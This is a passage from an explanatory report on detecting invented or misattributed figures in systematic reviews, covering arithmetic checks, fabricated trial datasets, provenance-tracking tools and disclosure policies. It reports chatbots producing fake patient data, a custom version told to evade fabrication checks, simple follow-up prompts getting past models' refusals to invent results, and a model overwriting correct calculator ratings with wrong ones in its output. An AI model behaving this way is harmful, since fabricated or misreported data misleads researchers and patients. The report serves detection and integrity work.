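The constructed line would pass both tests if it gave 1,200 patients instead of 120. In 1,200 patients, 941 responders are 78.4%, with an interval of 76.1% to 80.7%. A journal could therefore print exactly this line about a sound trial by accidentally dropping a zero. A failed test shows that something in the line is wrong or missing, but not that somebody invented it.

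Missing patients can also innocently explain an impossible percentage. If four of the 120 patients missed the final visit and 91 of the other 116 responded, the response rate is 78.4%, but a carelessly worded sentence may still mention all 120. Percentages also stop matching whole numbers of patients when statisticians adjust them for age or estimate missing results. An interval can be too narrow because researchers treated about 1,200 teeth in 120 patients as independent, which is a mistake in the analysis, not an invention.

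Such failures were common long before chatbots. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. A reviewer who excluded every paper with an inconsistency would lose a lot of genuine evidence, so when a test fails, it is better to reread the trial report or write to its authors.

Reviewers can also use a checklist to judge whether a whole trial is trustworthy. INSPECT-SR has 21 checks and is backed by Cochrane, which recommends applying it before data extraction. A Cochrane review team working on ivermectin developed another checklist, the Research Integrity Assessment, which covers retraction, registration before the trial began, ethics approval, the plausibility of the author group and the results, and the quality of reporting. The team used it to exclude more than 40% of the candidate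 trials from the first update of the review.

These checklists should work well against a trial that a chatbot invented outright, because it will have no registration or ethics approval, but they do not protect against a wrong number attributed to a sound trial.

### Data generated to be consistent

A model that runs code can generate records for 120 fictional patients and then calculate the response rate and interval from them. The results pass the arithmetic tests because they were actually calculated from those records.

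Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes an early demonstration by eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues, published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in November 2023. They had GPT-4 generate data on 300 fictional patients with keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea. The data favoured one type of corneal transplant over another, as the researchers had requested. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for the two operations up to two years after surgery.

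The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the fake data. They found that some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements taken before surgery did not correlate with those taken afterwards. A published table of averages would have hidden most of these signs, so reviewers who suspect a trial should ask for the patient records. When editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual records of 153 submitted trials, they found false data in 44% of the trials.

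But someone who knows the checks can evade them. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o generate 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 tests on them. They found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9%), including mismatched names, wrongly calculated ages and first visits on weekends. They then built a custom version of the chatbot told to avoid such flaws. Its 12 datasets showed 14 signs in 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

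Giving a model real statistics to imitate also helps it produce realistic data. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025) found that GPT-4o could produce realistic records of surgical patients from a verbal description, and that its data closely matched a real dataset when the prompt included that dataset's summary statistics.

In *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis* (2025), Joranger, Lafontan and Brevik, three lecturers at a Norwegian university, used ChatGPT to produce two fake student papers, one based on interviews and one on statistics. The statistical dataset took 16 hours, including the time they spent learning how to make it. They supplied slightly altered correlations from real data so that the ten variables would relate to each other plausibly. Writing the paper took another 3.5 hours.

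The lecturers then repeated ChatGPT's calculations with standard statistical software and found that 9 of the 28 correlations in one table were wrong. They had also asked for a regression with robust standard errors, which allow for uneven scatter in the data. ChatGPT presented the results as new, but the numbers were identical to those in the first table. The paper therefore contained invented data and some invented results. Recalculation could expose only the results that did not follow from the data, not the fact that the people in the data were fictional.

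Joranger and colleagues judged that the paper would have earned a pass, partly because examiners at their university don't usually rerun students' analyses. That judgement is weak evidence because they assessed their own product and no independent examiner graded it. The wrong calculations are better evidence, although they came from models available in late 2024.

Generated data can also be too regular. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared measurements from an electrical circuit with data from scripts that a language model had written. In the experiment, voltage and current each had their own measurement noise, so the resistance differed from the value in the formula by about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data, the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error, evidently because the script had calculated one quantity from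 the others.

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training. One circuit experiment can't support such a broad claim. Perfect agreement is a useful warning sign, but a user could remove it by adding random noise to each column.

A newer test looks for numbers that don't fit the table around them. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) uses a language model to measure how predictable a table's words are with the numbers hidden, and then how predictable the digits are on their own. Fabricated tables combine conventional headings with unusual digits more often than genuine tables do. The detector combines the gap between the two measures with simpler signs, such as repeated values and columns in suspiciously neat order.

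Researchers tested a detector on real papers about language processing and on fakes invented by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen real paper 98.7% of the time. This fell to 88.3% for fakes from the newer GPT-5.2, which the detector had not seen in training. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye managed about 66%.

A detector with the lower score would cause many false accusations if few papers were fake. It might catch 80% of fakes while wrongly flagging 20% of real papers, so among 1,000 papers with ten fakes, it would flag eight fakes and 198 real papers. Medical tables also follow different conventions, so the detector would need new tests before reviewers could use it on trials.

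Chatbots' refusals provide only partial protection against deliberate fabrication. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) reports that Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg tested 13 models. When asked for a machine-learning paper with invented results, Grok-4 supplied fake data. GPT-5 refused or redirected every single-message request. After simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some of the requests, although Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant.

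### Asking the same question again

A reader without a source document can ask the chatbot again and compare the answers. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, automates this by having the model answer a prompt several times and scoring each sentence of one answer by its agreement with the others. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "three quarters" and "75%", and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

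Both methods rely on a model's tendency to repeat what it has learned well, while its guesses often vary. Suppose a model gives 100 figures, of which it learned 60 and invented 40. When asked again, it consistently repeats 57 of the learned figures but only 10 of the invented ones. Invented figures therefore make up 30 of the 33 unstable answers (91%) and 10 of the 67 stable ones (15%). At these hypothetical rates, an unstable answer is good evidence of invention, but a stable answer is still too unreliable for a meta-analysis.

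Stable answers can be wrong because some models tend strongly towards one arbitrary value, like the tuned Gemma model that always gave 17. A model may also have learned an error that many web pages repeat. A model that reads the wrong column of a table may well do so again, and a second model can make the same mistake.

Each question should be asked in a separate conversation, since a model that sees its earlier answer may repeat it. The software must also choose tokens partly at random. If it always picks the most likely one, the model will tend to give the same answer every time, whether or not it learned the figure.

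### Matching the words as well as the number

When the source documents are available, the obvious check is to search them for the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in papers by research agents passed this check. The value 0.1000, for example, appeared 24 times in one agent's files, but the closest match was a software setting, not the result the paper described.

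Their checker also compares words. It collects the meaningful words around a number in the paper and the words that label each matching value in the files. The score for a match is

shared words / √(different words in total × words around the number)

Suppose nine words surround the number, four words label the value in the file, and three words appear in both. There are ten different words, so the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32, well above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

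Common words can produce a high score by chance, so the checker repeats the search with ten nearby false values. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original figure only if it scores higher than all ten.

Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%), but it certified only about 23% of all the results. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, identified more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The best approach is for the strict checker to settle the clear cases and for people to read the rest.

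### Recording the source during extraction

*MetaRigor* describes a system that records provenance as the model extracts each number. It starts from a protocol that a researcher has approved and works as follows:

1. The system gathers all reports of the same trial, including supplements and registry entries, so that it doesn't mistake two papers about one trial for two trials.
2. The protocol defines each result the review needs by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and method of analysis.
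3. The model extracts results from the reports and labels each one as a match, a mismatch or unresolved.
4. For every number in a matching result, the model cites a document and a place in it.
5. A program checks that the document is among those allowed, then retrieves the text at that place. It stores the text with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
6. If the program can't read the citation, the document isn't allowed or the retrieval fails, it rejects the number and the whole result that contains it.

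If a model produced "78.4%" from its training data without citing a passage, the program would reject the figure. When a report gives only some of the numbers, the system keeps those and leaves the rest blank.

However, the program checks only whether the cited passage exists, not whether it supports the number. A model could therefore cite a real paragraph for an invented value and still pass the check.

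The system, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, had to find 195 results in ten systematic reviews. A result counted as correct only if all its numbers were right, which meant four numbers for an outcome such as death and six for a comparison of averages. Going by the published percentages, the system delivered 209 complete results before the source check, of which 174 were correct. The check removed six wrong results and four correct ones. That left 199 results, 29 of which were wrong even though every number in them had a valid source.

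On extraction alone, MetaRigor was only slightly better than Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent using the same model, which got 165 results right. When the researchers replaced the model with GPT-6.1 Terra, MetaRigor delivered 144 complete results, of which 134 were correct. It made fewer errors but left more gaps, which are safer than errors.

The difference was much larger in the final manuscripts. In seven reviews that the systems carried through to a written report, the researchers scored 224 of 241 facts as correct in MetaRigor's manuscripts and 110 of 217 in Codex's. MetaRigor does not let the model reconsider established results while it writes. This restriction probably helped, although the systems also differed in other ways.

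Another test shows why such restrictions are useful. Without the explicit task rules, the model called a calculator eight times while rating the certainty of evidence. The calculator gave the right rating every time, but the model replaced four of the ratings with wrong ones in its final output.

### A real number under the wrong outcome

A figure can have a source location and still be the wrong one. For SELECT2, the stroke trial discussed earlier, the review needed deaths within 90 days, but OpenHands CLI entered deaths in hospital. MetaRigor selected the right figures, and Codex delivered no result.

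The two sets of counts are compatible with each other. Deaths rise between the earlier and later time points in both groups, and the group sizes fall by one and three patients, as they would if a few were lost to follow-up. Each set also makes sense on its own, so no arithmetic test would have exposed the error.

A program that checked only for a valid document, place and passage would also have accepted the hospital deaths, because they are in the trial report. MetaRigor avoided the error at the matching step, where the model compares the time point with the protocol. That comparison depends on the model's judgement, so a person still needs to read the passage and check whether it describes the right outcome.

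OpenHands' final table listed the hospital deaths as deaths within 90 days. A reader would have had to check the trial report to notice the mistake.

### Letting a person edit each value

*AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviewer a more direct role. The tool produces a forest plot, a chart that shows each study's estimate and interval above the pooled result. The reviewer uploads the papers and chooses the treatment, comparison and outcome. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the paper's tests, then extracts the numbers and explains how it found them. The reviewer can change any value before standard statistical software calculates the result.

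Four clinical experts and four graduate students tested the tool on material from 18 Cochrane reviews. The times cover both data extraction and judgements about each study's risk of bias:

| Group | Correct values, by hand | Correct values, tool alone | Correct values, tool plus edits | Minutes per plot, by hand | Minutes per plot, tool plus edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.9% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 53.8 | 26.5 |
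| Experts | 45.8% | 82.5% | 90.2% | 70.4 | 29.8 |

The manual results in the AutoForest test are surprisingly poor. In one example, an expert got only three of eight numbers right because they did not find the data for one study and used the wrong results section. In the six working reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, people without a model made errors in only 11% of items. The AutoForest participants may have been less familiar with the trials than a review team would be, so the test probably exaggerates the tool's advantage over careful manual work.

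Experts changed 10.4% of the values, which cut the error rate by a little under half, from 17.5% to 9.8%. Students changed 2.8% and removed about a fifth of the errors. These figures are rough because each group had only four people, but they suggest that an edit button helps most when the user knows what to look for.

One of the reported p-values fails an arithmetic check. Pronesti and colleagues give p < 0.001 for the time saved, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on eight participants. The test uses the direction of each person's change in time and its size relative to the other changes. Eight differences can have only 2⁸, or 256, combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. The most likely explanation is an innocent one, that the team may have analysed individual plots and written the number of participants beside the result. Times roughly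 halved in both groups, whatever the correct p-value is.

AutoForest shows the paper beside the extracted numbers but does not highlight the passage that a number came from. Pronesti and colleagues say that highlighting would make checking much easier. Users rated the model's explanations 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness in checking extracted data, but a model can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong value. MetaRigor stores the source passage, but its tests did not measure how long people take to check one.

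Even with AutoForest, a person took nearly half an hour per plot, and about one value in ten was still wrong after the experts' edits. Reviewers could save some of that time by automating the arithmetic tests and linking every number to its passage. They would still have to read the passages for the outcome data, because neither step checks whether a genuine number is matched to the right result.

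## Disclosure rules and reporting standards

Readers of a review can't know whether a reviewer read the passage behind every number unless the authors report it. Several organisations now expect authors to declare how they used AI. Their rules mostly apply to a paper as a whole, so readers may learn that a model extracted data but not which numbers it supplied.

### Rules for systematic reviews

The most detailed policy comes from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or publish evidence syntheses. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) applies to anyone who writes a review for one of the four. Authors may use AI, with human oversight, if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review.

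Authors should declare any use in which AI "makes or suggests judgements", which explicitly includes extracting numbers from a study. They should give the tool's name and version, the date and purpose of use, evidence that the tool suits the task, its limitations and any financial interest they have in it. They should also describe any steps taken to verify the output. They need to publish prompts and outputs only "wherever possible and practical", so a team could comply without showing where any particular value came from. The statement sets no penalty for authors who ignore it.

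The joint position builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone involved in reviews, including software developers and publishers. In slides for the US National Academies, the RAISE team says it began with an online survey that drew 164 responses. It posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in summer 2025. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the software company Nested Knowledge, dates the framework it summarises to April 2026. Flemyng and colleagues worked from version 2.1 but tell authors to use the latest version.

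RAISE binds an organisation only if that organisation adopts it. Training slides from Cochrane list a recommendation that organisations write standards for AI into their policies and monitor its use. RAISE may also influence the National Academies, which are updating their standards for systematic reviews and scheduled a talk on the new version for April 2026.

NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Under its 2024 position statement on AI in evidence generation, companies and other organisations that send it evidence should declare their use of AI, justify the method and describe the human input.

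### PRISMA and an unofficial extension

PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews, already has items on automation tools, but its developers wrote them before chatbots became common. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), engineers at Hamburg University of Technology, proposed a more detailed checklist called PRISMA-trAIce in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*. It covers the full prompts, the model's settings and the stage of the review at which authors used each tool. (The paper gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17.)

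One item covers human checking in unusual detail. Authors should report what proportion of the model's outputs people verified, whether the checkers worked independently, and how the outputs were presented to them, since seeing the model's number first can bias a checker. But no item requires authors to report where in the source each extracted value appears.

Holst and colleagues adapted their items from existing guidelines instead of convening experts to agree on them. They argue that a formal process could take years and produce a checklist that is already out of date. In August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues, members of the executive group that oversees PRISMA, publicly declined to endorse the checklist in *PRISMA-trAIce*. They object that its developers used the PRISMA name without following the group's procedures and said little about how they chose the items.

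Both sides agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI tools, and Moher and colleagues wrote that an official version would be available "soon". Until then, review authors can use the unofficial items on prompts and human checking, as long as they don't present them as a PRISMA standard.

### Rules for medical journals

Many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors. In January 2026, the group added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether and how they used AI, in both the cover letter and the paper. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that authors should name the tool and state what they used it for. Authors should review the output carefully, but the section does not require them to report how they checked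 it, which version of the tool they used or what prompts they entered.

ICMJE also rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source, which supports the strict view that a model's answer is not evidence. Under this rule, an author can't cite a chatbot for a response rate of 78.4%. The rule does less to stop an author who gives the figure with no reference, or who cites a real source that doesn't contain it.

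Failing to disclose AI use may lead to corrective action, and journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE can't impose this policy on other journals, and in May 2025 it stopped listing the journals that claim to follow its recommendations, so readers have to check each journal's own policy.

Some policies are stricter. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, requires authors to report the full prompt used to generate any research results, along with the tool, its version and the date and time of the query. An editor can then see whether an author told the model to fill every cell of a table, which makes invented values more likely. But rerunning the prompt may produce a different number, so the editor can't use it to confirm the figure.

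### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, punishes authors for unchecked output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced the penalty on X in May 2026, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. An author whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output faces a one-year ban. Dietterich's reasoning, quoted by 404 Media, is that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

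Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces existing standards and is not a new rule. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. Dietterich had announced that after a ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their work before they could submit it to arXiv. Sigurðsson describes a milder practice, in which arXiv imposes this condition in some cases and typically lifts it after three accepted papers.

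Dietterich's examples of evidence include invented references and a leftover note from the model that the data in a table are "illustrative" and need replacing with real numbers. The note is direct evidence of invented results, but if an author deletes it and keeps the numbers, arXiv would need another way to prove that nobody ran the experiment.

None of the policies in this table requires a source location for each value:

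| Policy | Who it covers | What authors should disclose | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position (Flemyng and colleagues) | Authors of reviews for the four organisations | Tool, version, date, purpose, validation, limitations and checks; prompts and outputs where practical | No penalty stated |
| ICMJE | Authors at journals that adopt it | Tool, purpose and how they used it | Possible corrective action or finding of misconduct |
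| PRISMA 2020 | Authors at journals that require it | Automation tools used in the review | Left to the journal |
| PRISMA-trAIce (Holst and colleagues) | Volunteers | Tool, version, stage, full prompts and share of outputs checked | None |
| arXiv's ban (CERN Courier) | Everyone who submits to arXiv | The ban applies whether or not they disclose | One-year ban, sometimes followed by a peer-review condition |

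### How many authors disclose

*How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. Only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI, which the summary describes as probable underreporting. ICMJE, by contrast, calls the use of AI "ubiquitous".

The letters do not show how many of those authors had used AI, so the share who complied is unknown. A disclosure rate of 5.7% would mean that about one user in five disclosed if 30% of the authors had used AI, and fewer than one in ten if 60% had.

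Published papers also show signs of undisclosed AI use. Glynn (2024) collected 500 examples of suspected undeclared AI use in the academic literature and argued that they were probably a small fraction of the total, since much of it may be undetectable. Glynn concluded that publishers should enforce their policies in the cases they can detect. The collection is now two years old, and it can't show how common undisclosed use is because it contains only papers that somebody had reason to suspect.

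The disclosures authors do make may be little help in finding invented figures. At the JAMA Network journals, the most commonly disclosed use of AI was correcting or refining language, which 68% of the disclosures mentioned. An editor learns little from such a disclosure about whether a model also supplied a figure, such as a standard error.

Even language editing can introduce false information. Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, asked a chatbot only to polish a commentary, and it added a false reference. Under the joint position, authors generally don't need to declare AI that improves a manuscript's spelling, grammar or structure. The exemption is reasonable, because otherwise nearly every paper might carry a declaration, but a compliant author could pass on an invented item without disclosing any use of AI.

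### Whether the rules have reduced invention

No study has shown that a disclosure rule reduced the number of invented references or figures. Many publishers already had policies on undeclared AI use when Glynn wrote in 2024, and invented references kept increasing afterwards. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that moderation by preprint servers and checks by journals caught only a fraction of them. Disclosure rules may have slowed the increase, but nobody has compared similar journals with and without them.

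It is too early to judge arXiv's ban. The data in both large audits of references end before May 2026, when Dietterich announced the ban. Researchers could test its effect by comparing how the share of unmatched references changed after that month on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. If the share fell on all three, better chatbots would be a more likely explanation than the ban.

Submission counts are a poor substitute for that test because they don't show how many papers contain invented material. In October 2026, arXiv also limited how many papers each author can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server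 keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate was about 1,350 in both months.

### Does disclosure assign responsibility?

Authors are already responsible for their papers, although supporters of disclosure argue that disclosure makes a named person answer for what the model wrote. This responsibility matters because a chatbot can't correct a paper or explain a result to an editor. Flemyng and colleagues hold authors accountable for the content and findings of a review, including the decision to use AI, and ICMJE makes people responsible for all the material they submit. arXiv can ban an author even if they never mentioned a chatbot.

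Disclosure provides a record, which is most useful after somebody has found an error. If a team declared that a model extracted the outcomes and two people checked them, an editor who later finds ten invented values can ask what the checkers did. Without the declaration, the editor would first have to establish where the values came from.

Disclosure can also show peer reviewers where to look, as its supporters say, but only if the teams that used a model disclose it. Suppose 300 teams used a model to extract data for their reviews and only 60 disclosed it. Editors who checked only those 60 reviews would miss the other 240. They might also miss the worst cases, if authors who hide their use of a model check its output less carefully. Checking a random sample of numbers from every review would avoid this problem.

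Critics object that extra scrutiny of declared cases penalises honesty. An author who admits to using a model may face harder questions than one who conceals it, which gives both a reason not to disclose future use. This effect is plausible, but the low disclosure rates don't prove it, because some authors may not know the rule and others may think that it doesn't cover language editing.

### The dispute over sanctions

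Tougher penalties could discourage concealment. Anna Abalkina, who campaigns for research integrity, told Times Higher Education that she welcomed arXiv's ban because there are plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them. She sees paper mills as the ban's main target and notes that legitimate authors can appeal.

Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban at scale. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals, and thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references. If they pursued only a few, the ban would be a weak deterrent. This seems the most serious practical objection, given how many support requests arXiv already receives.

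Others think the penalty is too harsh. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the economist Jim Miller argues that relying on a chatbot for references is like a speeding offence and doesn't make someone a deceptive scholar. ScienceAlert objects to punishing a whole team for one member's mistake and points out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments.

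arXiv has partly answered the objection about teams. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that co-authors typically share responsibility, but only if they consented to being listed. With a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would rely on the group to identify and discipline the person who submitted the paper without clearance. A small team has less protection, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found invented references to be especially common among small and early-career teams. A strictly enforced ban might therefore fall most heavily on junior researchers.

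The larger problem for research figures is that moderators can detect an invented reference much more easily than an invented value. If authors check only that their references exist, the ban could reduce invented references without reducing invented values.

### Publishing the extraction table

Critics of disclosure prefer a record for each number. Reviewers would deposit their extraction table in a public archive, with the place in the source beside every value. The earlier example of a trial in which 83 of 120 patients responded might produce this constructed entry:

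| Value | Outcome and group | Source | Extracted by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83/120 | Response at 12 weeks, all patients who started treatment | Trial report, page 6, second table | Model | Second reviewer, who read the table |

If the model had entered 83 out of 106, using only patients who attended the final visit, a reader could open the same table and find the mistake. If it had invented the number, the source column would be blank or the cited page would not contain the value. A declaration that "a model assisted with data extraction" would be the same in all three cases.

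The table also helps after publication, because someone who finds an error in one value can identify the other values the same model supplied, check them, and rerun the meta-analysis without any that have no source. With only a general disclosure, that person would have to extract all the review's data again.

*MetaRigor*'s fully sourced results still contained errors, so a source location does not guarantee that a value is correct. A deposited table makes such errors easier to find only if someone reads the cited passages, and many published tables may never be read carefully.

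Recording the locations by hand could also take up most of the time a model saves. The six working reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied had about 148 data items per study. At an assumed 15 seconds per item, recording the locations would take 37 minutes, while the model saved a median of 41 minutes. Software can record the locations automatically, and reviewers could start with the outcome data, where errors are most common and do the most harm.

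Some evidence supports building checks into software instead of relying on declarations. Tay tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and found that these tools, unlike general chatbots, almost never invent references. Tay attributes this to the way the tools retrieve real papers and use code, not the model, to verify each citation. A similar check on numbers would still miss misattributed figures, which people would have to catch.

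Requiring these tables would extend current practice modestly. PRISMA 2020 already has authors state whether their extracted data are publicly available, and the joint position encourages them to publish a model's outputs. Journals would need to make the deposit compulsory and add the source column. No trial has tested whether this would reduce invented values, and some authors would no doubt fill in the column carelessly. Still, the requirement would be easier to enforce than disclosure, because an editor can see that a table is missing but usually can't tell whether an author used a chatbot.
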